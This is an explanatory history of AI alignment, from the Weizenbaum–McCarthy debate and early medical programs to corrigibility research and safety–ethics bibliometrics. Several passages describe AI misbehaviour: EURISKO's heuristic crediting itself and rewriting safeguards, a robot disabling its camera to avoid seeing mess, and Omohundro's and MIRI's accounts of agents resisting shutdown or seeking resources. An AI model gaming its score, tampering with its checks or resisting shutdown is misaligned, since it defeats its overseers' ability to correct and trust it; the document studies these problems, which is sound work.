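Weizenbaum answered by comparing computer therapy to prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. He wrote that lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders, but asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. Surgeons have to regard a patient with some detachment while they operate, and he believed that many of them end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves that way, and that it would spread an image of human beings that would do far too much harm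 to the whole culture. He could not see how such a system would cure anyone in a full enough sense of the word.

Two days later McCarthy replied that he would not call lobotomy a cure if it destroys essential parts of a person's personality. Under this definition, harm to patients counts in judging whether a treatment cures them. If talking to a machine makes people think of themselves as objects, a proper trial should look for that side effect. A machine that caused it would not really have cured them.

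McCarthy conceded that he knew of no program he would support as a therapist, and he thought work on one was premature until people understood mental processes better. So in 1976 neither man wanted a computer treating patients, but McCarthy wanted to leave the possibility open. He challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate that would include the question of whether it was immoral even to try.

McCarthy has the stronger argument about harm to patients. Weizenbaum wrote that computer therapy "necessarily" gives patients a degraded picture of themselves, but he offered no evidence. The experience with ELIZA points to a different mistake, which was that users thought too highly of the machine.

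Weizenbaum's claim about culture holds up better. A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with patients who don't. Suppose computer therapy helped every patient who tried it, but over thirty years people in general came to feel that listening to someone in distress was a job for machines. Both groups in the trial would live through the same change, so comparing them would not reveal it. Weizenbaum did not show that anything like this would happen, and he admitted that others might disagree, but McCarthy's test could not have ruled it out.

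### Buchanan's review

Bruce Buchanan, a colleague of McCarthy's at Stanford, had a more practical interest in the dispute because he helped build MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) summarized the book as a short argument. In his summary, Weizenbaum argues that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe. Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

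Buchanan doubted that the first premise was as simple as it sounds, since it is desirable to treat people as anonymous units in an election, for example. He also thought that Weizenbaum's rule against research with unforeseeable side effects would forbid almost anything interesting. He was most distressed by Weizenbaum's suggestion that scientists need not explain why a line of research should stop. He asked how the public and its representatives could ever make an informed decision if scientists gave no reasons.

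Buchanan shared one of Weizenbaum's concerns, that some programs were so complex that nobody understood the basis of their decisions, and that managers and doctors had stopped feeling responsible for the results. He proposed changing both the programs and the people who used them. He thought a program was less dangerous if it could lay out its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. A competent manager, in his view, would understand that reasoning and remain able and willing to overrule the program. Buchanan considered this close to the division of labour that Wiener had recommended, and more constructive than Weizenbaum's refusals.

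The proposal is sensible and gives builders something to do, but its weak point is that it depends on "willingness", which programmers can't supply. ELIZA's users believed in it on much weaker evidence than a printed chain of reasoning, and a busy doctor might accept a convincing explanation without checking it. Buchanan repeated Weizenbaum's complaint that some physicians had become mere conduits between their patients and the drug companies, so he knew that people can give up their judgment even when no computer is involved.

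### The right purpose and the right to decide

McCarthy and Weizenbaum were partly answering different questions. One was whether people can give a machine the right purpose, which Wiener had asked about the bottle factory. McCarthy tended to see trouble with computers in a similar way, and wrote that when somebody puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, people should criticise the assumptions. Weizenbaum cared most about the other question, whether a machine should hold an office such as judge or therapist at all, which cannot be settled by correcting a program's assumptions.

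If a program always predicted correctly how a wise and fair judge would rule, nobody could complain that it had a bad proxy for justice, but there would still be the question of whether a court should let it decide cases. The law professor Eugene Volokh would say that it should, provided that the program's written opinions were as good as a human judge's. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said that it becomes hard to explain why we should prefer judges who have been shown to do worse work. McCarthy made the same argument about cures.

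Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, would say no. He argues that even a perfectly accurate prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This is close to Weizenbaum's complaint about the bases of a computer's decisions, and it applies even if the decisions are right.

If a pollster could predict every election without error, a country could cancel the vote and install the predicted winner. It would have the same government that an election would have produced, but the voters would not have chosen it. Similarly, a person who loses a court case may have a claim to more than a correct result. They may also be owed a decision by somebody who has weighed their reasons and can answer for the result.

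How far courts resemble elections depends on what judges do. The law article *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* asks whether law can determine the result of a case regardless of the judge's personal inclinations, and proposes testing this by asking whether a programmer could make a computer do the judge's work. If the law settles every case, a human judge may add little except the risk of bias. If it leaves some cases open, somebody has to choose and take responsibility for the choice. Kuipers thought that a human must be responsible for whatever a machine does until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

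Psychotherapy is a better case for McCarthy, because most patients care more about recovering than about who has the authority to treat them. But some may also want another person's attention. If a program only removed their symptoms, its objective would leave out part of what they wanted, and Weizenbaum's objection to the machine would partly become a criticism of that objective.

Requiring judges to be human does not settle the question of purpose either. A human judge can pursue the wrong ends, as Lederberg's remark about moral leaders implies. If a judge signs whatever a program recommends, a mistake in the program's objective affects the defendant just as it would if the program were the judge.

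## Three medical programs before 2000

While Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued over whether a computer should ever treat patients, other people were building programs for hospitals and medical schools. MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections using rules its builders wrote by hand. A program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London chose which applicants to interview by imitating how staff had chosen them before. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. All of these programs did well on their builders' tests, but the London program discriminated against applicants for years, and some of the Pittsburgh programs could have sent home patients who belonged in intensive care.

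### MYCIN's handwritten rules

Shortliffe (1976), in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, described a program for a common emergency: a patient has a serious infection, and the doctor must choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the germ. MYCIN asked the doctor typed questions and then recommended drugs and doses. Its knowledge consisted of a few hundred rules, which Shortliffe, Buchanan and their colleagues worked out with specialists. In plain English, one of them was:

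*If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a standard purple dye), is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the findings support the conclusion. The specialists chose these numbers using their own judgment and did not mean them as probabilities, so a specialist who gave 0.7 for streptococcus was not claiming a 30% chance that the germ was something else. If the doctor was unsure of a finding, MYCIN weakened the conclusion. For example, if the doctor was certain about the dye and the shape but only 0.8 certain that the organism grew in chains, the rule would support streptococcus at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

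Several rules could point to the same germ. Suppose one supports it at 0.6 and another at 0.5. Simple addition would give 1.1, which is more than certain, so MYCIN let the second rule close only part of the gap that the first had left:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The order of the rules does not affect the result. The formula works best when the rules draw on separate evidence. If both use the same laboratory finding, the program counts it twice and assigns too much certainty to the conclusion, so the people writing the rules had to watch for overlaps.

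A doctor could also ask MYCIN why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would print the rules involved. This let the doctor judge whether the advice made sense for the patient before following it, the safeguard Buchanan recommended in his reply to Weizenbaum. It also helped the specialists trace bad advice to a particular rule and rewrite it. But the explanations contained only the rules, which, as in other expert systems, didn't state their purpose, so the doctor still had to keep that purpose in mind.

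### How good was the advice?

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. An earlier test on blood infections had been hard to interpret, partly because it was not blinded. This time a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases from a county hospital's files. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

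Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. The table gives some of the results:

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable germ (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
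| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the study is good evidence that the program could match specialists on paper, but not that it was better. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation.

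The two columns measure different things. A prescriber could get a perfect score for covering treatable germs by giving every patient every antibiotic. The patients' own doctors overprescribed to a lesser degree. In six of the ten cases, they prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN covered every treatable germ while prescribing more selectively. However, fewer than five of the eight raters accepted its advice in three cases where it had recommended penicillin alone and at least half of the raters wanted a combination of drugs. The specialists disagreed about how far to guard against unlikely germs when doing so meant extra side effects. Whoever wrote MYCIN's rules had to take a side, and another team of experts might have chosen differently.

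Despite these results, MYCIN never entered routine care. The ratings measured only the quality of its prescriptions, and Yu and colleagues ended by listing what they had not tested: whether practising doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what legal issues it would raise. The practical obstacles alone were probably enough to keep it out of use. The program ran on a large shared computer, years before doctors had computers on their desks, and had no connection to hospital records. A doctor with a very sick patient would have had to find a terminal and type in answers for about half an hour, for advice that covered only a few kinds of infection. It was also unsettled who would be liable if the advice was wrong.

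### Copying the admissions panel

St George's used its program on real applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, helped read applications and found the work slow. The school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written forms alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most of the selection happened before the interviews. Franglen wanted to save time, and he also hoped a computer would judge everyone by the same standard, which his busy colleagues did not.

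He studied how the panel graded applications, wrote a program to do the same and adjusted it until the two agreed. By 1979 the program's grades matched the panel's 90–95% of the time, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection, according to *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988). The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

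IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could be penalized 15 points for a non-European name and that women were penalized three points on average. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls passing an open office in 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications on a computer. Collier asked him to try one candidate in two versions. The candidate scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman, an 18-point gap that equals the two penalties combined. Low scores were good, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman, though nothing else on the form had changed.

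Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the law against racial discrimination. On 25 February 1988, the Commission published its findings that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year might have missed an interview because of their sex or racial origin. It decided against issuing a formal notice under the Race Relations Act. An education minister told Parliament in a written answer, *St George's Medical School*, that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had changed its procedures. The school offered places to three people it had rejected.

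### Why agreement was the wrong test

*A Blot on the Profession* stresses that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. That is probably true, but the design was flawed because it reproduced the existing system. The school presumably wanted to find the applicants who would make the best doctors. Franglen instead programmed the computer to grade them as the panel had. Past decisions were a convenient proxy for good ones, but they contained the panel's prejudices along with its knowledge.

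The test of agreement could not reveal this, and it gave a prejudiced program a higher score than a fair one. Suppose a panel considers 2,000 applicants, has room to interview 500, and unfairly passes over 60 people in favour of 60 others. A program that copied the panel perfectly would agree with it on all 2,000. An otherwise identical program that was fair would interview the 60 people the panel had passed over instead of the 60 who took their places. It would differ from the panel on 120 decisions and agree on only 94%. Anyone who used this test to choose between the programs would pick the unfair one, and could raise the fair one's score only by making it discriminate.

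Imitation of this kind fails differently from the optimisation in Wiener's bottle factory. The program's decisions were close to those the school had been making for years, rather than a surprising way to score well, so they did not look alarming to the people in charge. Automation did make the decisions more consistent, as Franglen had hoped. The program applied the same penalty to a foreign name every time, whereas several human readers might have disagreed about such an applicant, and one of them might have argued for an interview.

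Whether this program was misaligned depends partly on what the staff wanted. Collier writes that many of them were racist and sexist. If some assessors deliberately kept out women and members of ethnic minorities, then the program did what they intended, and the fault lay in their aims. If others believed they were judging merit, the program gave them a faulty version of what they wanted. Both could easily be true of one committee. In either case, the rejected applicants were harmed and could not see their scores.

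St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial called this worrying because it raised the question of what was happening elsewhere. The Commission could read the size of the penalty in St George's program, whereas a panel that works from impressions leaves little for an investigator to examine.

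### Learning that asthma is good for you

The Pittsburgh researchers wanted to know which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. According to Cooper and colleagues (1997), the disease put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. Treating people at home is cheaper, and can also be safer for those at low risk, because hospitals expose them to other infections. Buchanan, one of the researchers, had helped to build MYCIN from hand-written rules, but this time the programs learned from patient records. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* compared eight learning methods, using the records of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 others for testing.

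The team knew that accuracy would be a bad objective. About 11% of the patients died, so a program that predicted everyone would survive would be right 89% of the time but would send every dying patient home. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, a paper from the same project, describes a training method that counts some mistakes as worse than others. Sending home a patient who then dies can count for much more than admitting one who would have been fine.

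The project weighted mistakes carefully, but this did not protect it from a problem in the records. One method produced readable rules, including the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is very dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

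This example uses invented figures to show what would have happened if a hospital had acted on the rule. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because nearly all of them receive intensive care. If they were sent home instead, 20% would die. The program learns the 5% rate from the records, but it cannot learn the 20% rate because doctors rarely sent patients with asthma home. It therefore scores these patients as low-risk, the hospital sends them home, and their death rate rises from 5% to 20%.

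The hospital needed to know how likely a patient was to die without hospital care, but the program learned how likely similar patients had been to die after whatever care they got. Recorded deaths are a proxy that depends on treatment. A later program had a similar problem when it used health spending, which depends on access to care, as a proxy for illness. Testing the program on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because doctors had also sent those with asthma to intensive care, and most had survived. By the test of imagining a more capable system, this was a wrong objective rather than an error, because a more accurate program would have learned the same pattern more precisely.

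### A model that people could read

The most accurate programs in the project were neural networks, which make predictions by combining many adjustable numbers that individually mean little to a person. On one set of patients, they did much better than logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature of a patient a single weight. A common measure of such programs is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. The neural networks reached 0.86 on this measure, and logistic regression reached 0.77.

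The team still decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could have repaired that, for example by retraining them without the asthmatic patients. The team worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also survive more often because doctors treat them aggressively. A neural network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk without anyone knowing. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it.

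Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, and tried to get accuracy and readability together. Their model works like Samuel's checkers score, in that it adds up a contribution from each feature, but a contribution can follow any curve instead of rising in a straight line:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

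The terms with two features capture combined effects, such as cancer mattering more at some ages than at others. The model has 56 terms, and a final step converts their total into a probability of death. A doctor can view each term as a graph. The age term, for instance, contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those over 85. On the measure described above, the model scored 0.858 on these patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so its readability did not hurt its performance here.

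The graph for asthma repeated the old rule's error by showing that asthma lowered the risk score. An expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the score. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the neural network of the 1990s had also learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. The team did not notice at the time because the rule-learning program happened not to produce rules about either condition. If so, the team was right to keep the neural network away from patients, and for the reason it gave.

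Another graph showed that the model predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, apparently because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy. A missing result is useful for prediction as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model would lose this sign of health, although the patients would be no different.

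Reading the model does not show what the correct graph would be. The records contain too few asthmatic patients treated at home to show how high their risk is, and sending some home to find out would be unethical. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, which still understates the danger. Raising it requires a doctor's estimate, so the model then depends on expert judgment, just as MYCIN did. The asthma error was also easy to spot, because any doctor would find the rule absurd. Even a careful reader might miss a false pattern that sounded medically plausible.

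### Who could correct the programs

MYCIN's builders could inspect every rule and have the program list the ones it had used. They could correct a rule in minutes once they knew what it should be, though the raters' disagreement over penicillin shows that working this out was sometimes the hard part. The Pittsburgh team could correct a weight or a graph just as easily, but not a neural network, because it could not list the network's faults. The team had the authority to leave the network out of the trial and did so, accepting some loss of accuracy.

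The program at St George's was at least as easy to inspect as MYCIN. Evans could reveal the penalties by changing just two answers on a form, and removing them would have required no medical knowledge. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff who reviewed the program internally noticed that it used names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and Collier cites an internal memo in which Evans's manager told him to keep it confidential. When Collier asked how the school selected its students, the dean told him that he would not understand the computer program.

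The Commission criticised the many staff who did not know what was in the program, as well as those who knew and failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection should have to find out what such a program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted application forms to ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the racial mix of the people they accepted with that of all applicants. Schools could use this comparison to test the results directly, whether a panel or a computer had made the choice, without needing to understand the program.

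## How the concern became a research field called AI alignment

AI alignment became a named research field between about 2014 and 2016. Before that, people who found a machine pursuing the wrong goal usually treated it as a fault in one program, as Samuel did when he fixed the sign of his piece term. From the 1980s onward, a few researchers described such faults as examples of a general problem, and some expected it to get worse as machines became more capable. Meanwhile, other researchers were studying computer systems that treated people unfairly. The two groups have worked largely separately and still disagree about what "alignment" should cover.

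### EURISKO and the first general warnings

Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, or heuristics, in fields such as mathematics and war games. It could also write new heuristics, so Lenat gave each heuristic a score to separate good ones from bad. When the program made a valuable discovery, it raised the scores of the heuristics listed as having produced it and used them more often.

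One heuristic that EURISKO had written soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat reported in 1983 that he and his colleagues could not at first see why it scored so well. They then found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat wanted heuristics to make discoveries, but his scoring rewarded any heuristic that was credited with one. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which had to earn its points within the game, this heuristic changed the record used to score it. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because heuristics could rewrite the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved some of the code to where they could not change it.

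In 1984 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. He warned that it is always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will be carried out. The more methods a servant can choose from, he argued, the more can go wrong, and we may discover a misunderstanding too late to turn back. Wiener had given much the same warning, and Minsky even mentioned the monkey's paw. But Minsky also doubted that people know what they want. If he was right, even a machine that translated wishes perfectly into code would not solve the problem, because there may be no definite wish to translate.

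Ten years later Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington treated the worry as an engineering problem. They were building "softbots", programs that planned and carried out series of computer commands for a user. In *The First Law of Robotics*, they imagined asking a softbot to free some disk space and finding that it had deleted irreplaceable documents. They proposed two kinds of standing instruction. The first prohibited the softbot from making certain facts false, such as the fact that an important document exists. The second required it to restore certain things afterwards, such as files it had compressed to make room. The softbot then had to find a series of commands that obeyed both. This works for harms that somebody has listed. Weld and Etzioni left open how to define harm in general and called on other researchers to take up the question.

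### Friendly AI and basic drives

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* through a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted a field of study devoted to making AI benefit people once it could form and carry out plans in the real world.

Yudkowsky's most useful suggestion for handling mistakes in the goal itself was that a system should treat its programmers' statement of the goal as evidence of what they were trying to describe. Suppose programmers tell a system to reduce deaths in hospital, then realise they forgot about patients who die at home. If the system treats their first statement as the definition of its goal, it has a reason to resist the correction, because changing the goal would make it do less to reduce deaths in hospital. Under Yudkowsky's suggestion, the system would treat the correction as better evidence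 of what the programmers meant.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro explained why AI systems might commonly resist correction. He considered a robot designed only to play chess. If the robot can make plans about the world, it can work out that it cannot win games while switched off and would win more with extra computing power. It therefore has reasons to resist being switched off and to acquire more computers, although its designers gave it neither goal. Omohundro argued that very different goals would lead to the same "drives" unless designers took steps against them.

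Samuel was right in his reply to Wiener that his checkers program had no will, but Omohundro's argument implies that a machine does not need a will to resist its operators. Samuel's program was harmless because it could only choose moves on a board and had no information about the computer it ran on. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that reason about their own situation and plan well ahead, which were still hypothetical in 2008. In a later review of this early work, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called much of it "closely reasoned but not mathematical".

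### Russell and MIRI in 2014

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, helped make the problem respectable among computer scientists. In November 2014 he joined an online discussion on the website Edge about *The Myth Of AI*, a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, Russell expressed concern about machines that make very good decisions according to a measure that people have specified badly, and dismissed "spooky emergent consciousness" as the main worry.

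Russell gave a mathematical reason for this concern. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, suppose a program schedules drivers to get as many hours of driving as possible. Each ten-hour shift consists of d hours of driving and r hours of rest, so d + r = 10. The objective depends only on d, and every hour of rest takes away an hour of driving, so the program sets d = 10 and r = 0. A weaker program that could adjust each shift by only a few minutes would leave drivers most of their rest.

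Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from intelligence alone to intelligence provably aligned with human values. He added that they would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that in January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and that thousands of people signed it.

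His own proposal resembles Yudkowsky's. In conference slides, Russell (2017) set out three ideas: a robot's only objective should be to realise human values as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them mainly from human behaviour. Such a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off, because that person probably knows something about human values that the robot does not.

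At MIRI, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied the off switch in the 2014 paper "Corrigibility". They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Giving an ordinary goal-seeking agent this property is surprisingly hard. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 4. It has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it has a reason to get the button pressed. If they set the value to 10, the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to give one to any new program it writes. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Soares and his colleagues did not show that any proposal met all the requirements, and they left even this simple problem "wide-open".

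In December MIRI published a broader research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to make an agent reliably pursue the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make (see the extract in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*). The agenda gave the field definite questions, but much of it was about decision theory and logic for machines that did not yet exist.

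### Concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, brought the subject closer to existing machine learning. They concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot:

| Problem | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out other things people care about | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
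| Reward hacking | The system raises its score without doing the job | Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a little of the work | The robot must tell rubbish from lost property without asking every time |
| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things, some of them dangerous | The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket |
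| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory |

The first two problems come from a wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designers may know the right objective but have no practical way to check it often enough. The last two can arise even with a perfect objective. The paper therefore covered more than alignment in the narrow sense, and researchers could study its problems with small experiments on ordinary systems. EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic is an example of the second problem. The case of the pneumonia patients with asthma is close to the last, since a hospital that sent them home would change the conditions under which the records were collected.

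Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* also places the launch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Taylor et al. (2016) set out a second MIRI agenda, this one about machine learning. They divided the work into specifying the right objective and limiting the damage when the objective is wrong. The second approach assumes, as Wiener did, that people will probably leave something out.

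### Who first said "AI alignment"?

Nobody clearly coined the term, partly because several similar phrases came into use at different times. "Value alignment" goes back at least to Shapiro and Schachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002), which is listed in the contents of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* symposium. They asked when a user can trust a program to act on the user's behalf if it has different values and perceives the world in different terms.

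Most of the competing accounts of the term's origin date it to 2014. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit that October's "Corrigibility" paper with introducing the "AI alignment problem". A contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says the December agenda was the first MIRI paper to use the term. In another LessWrong thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the contributor davidad traces it to Russell's comment of November 2014.

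Russell may have suggested the word to MIRI in conversation earlier that year, according to one participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Another asked Russell directly, and he said he had not coined the name. These forum recollections cannot establish who coined it, but they agree that Russell and MIRI were considering similar wording that year.

The later date refers to the narrower noun phrase "AI alignment". Jha and colleagues find that it first appears around 2016, in writing by Yudkowsky, by Taylor and her co-authors, and by the researcher Paul Christiano. "Value alignment" was in print by 2002, Russell and MIRI made alignment the name of a problem in late 2014, and "AI alignment" became a name for the field over the next few years. Davidad dates its wider spread to 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum adopted it.

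Russell and MIRI also seem to have meant different things by the term before most people had heard it. MIRI later recalled that Russell meant giving a machine good goals, while MIRI meant any technique for getting good results from a powerful machine, including limiting what it could do.

### Bias in computer systems

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, an early attempt to describe unfair software in general. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. One of their examples was an airline-owned flight-reservation system that tended to put its owner's flights on the first screen of results, from which travel agents usually booked. The system already did what its owner wanted, so specifying its objective more accurately would not have helped passengers or rival airlines.

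Friedman and Nissenbaum classified biases by origin. Some exist in society before anyone writes the program, like the prejudices that Franglen copied at St George's. Others come from technical limits or choices, such as the need to show results one screen at a time. Others emerge only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. Friedman and Nissenbaum concluded that people should judge software by its freedom from bias as well as its reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

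The paper belonged to a wider movement called "value sensitive design". Gabriel and Ghazavi describe how, since the early 1990s, it had combined software engineering with fields such as philosophy and anthropology, and asked designers to consult the people a technology would affect. Wiener wanted a competent critic to watch the machine, whereas value sensitive design consults the people the machine could harm before anyone chooses its objective.

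Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues report in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that AI ethics research gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. One such case was the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Ethics researchers gathered at new conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency. They usually studied existing systems, often with affected communities, while safety researchers more often expressed their questions mathematically and focused on future systems.

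### How far apart are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate safety and ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to select the relevant papers and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list. By this test, 44.6% were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

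They next looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 were between the two groups. If two groups of similar size mixed freely, about half of their collaborations would be between the groups.

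The main difficulty is that Roytburg and Miller labeled 51% of these authors as mixed, because their papers matched keywords from both lists, but did not count them as a separate group when calculating the 83.1%. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration counted was within safety, within ethics or between the two, so Roytburg and Miller must have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. In both cases, the figure probably overstates the separation, because the mixed authors are the people most likely to connect the two fields.

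They also describe the links between the groups as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would be true with or without a divide. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a divide, since chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

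The study shows a gap in who works with whom, but it infers researchers' fields from keywords and uses co-authorship as a proxy for the exchange of ideas. It therefore counts two people who read and cite each other but never write a paper together as unconnected. In a survey of 93 researchers, Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than others and valued research on human subjects less. They recruited mainly from a conference that brings both groups together, so researchers who don't attend may be even further apart.

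### One problem or several?

In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the writer Brian Christian treats biased risk scores and game-playing programs that exploit their scoring as parts of one subject. The argument for this is that both kinds of program do something other than what people wanted. Franglen's program matched past decisions, and the CoastRunners program collected points. Methods also carry over from one kind of problem to the other. Caruana's readable model exposed a false pattern about asthma, and it could expose a racial penalty in the same way.

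Gabriel and Ghazavi also see continuity, and extend it to older technology such as Haussmann's wide boulevards in Paris, which made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. Unlike a street, a learning system can respond to circumstances and find solutions that surprise its designers. On this view, AI makes an old problem harder because more of what happens depends on the machine's choices.

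Jha and colleagues think the shared name "alignment" hides different problems. Researchers who fear an AI takeover want to align the goals of future, highly capable systems, while those concerned with social harm want to align the effects of present systems, which depend on institutions as well as software. Because work on one problem can set back the other, Jha and colleagues suggest separate reviewer pools and conferences for each, while Roytburg and Miller want joint ones.

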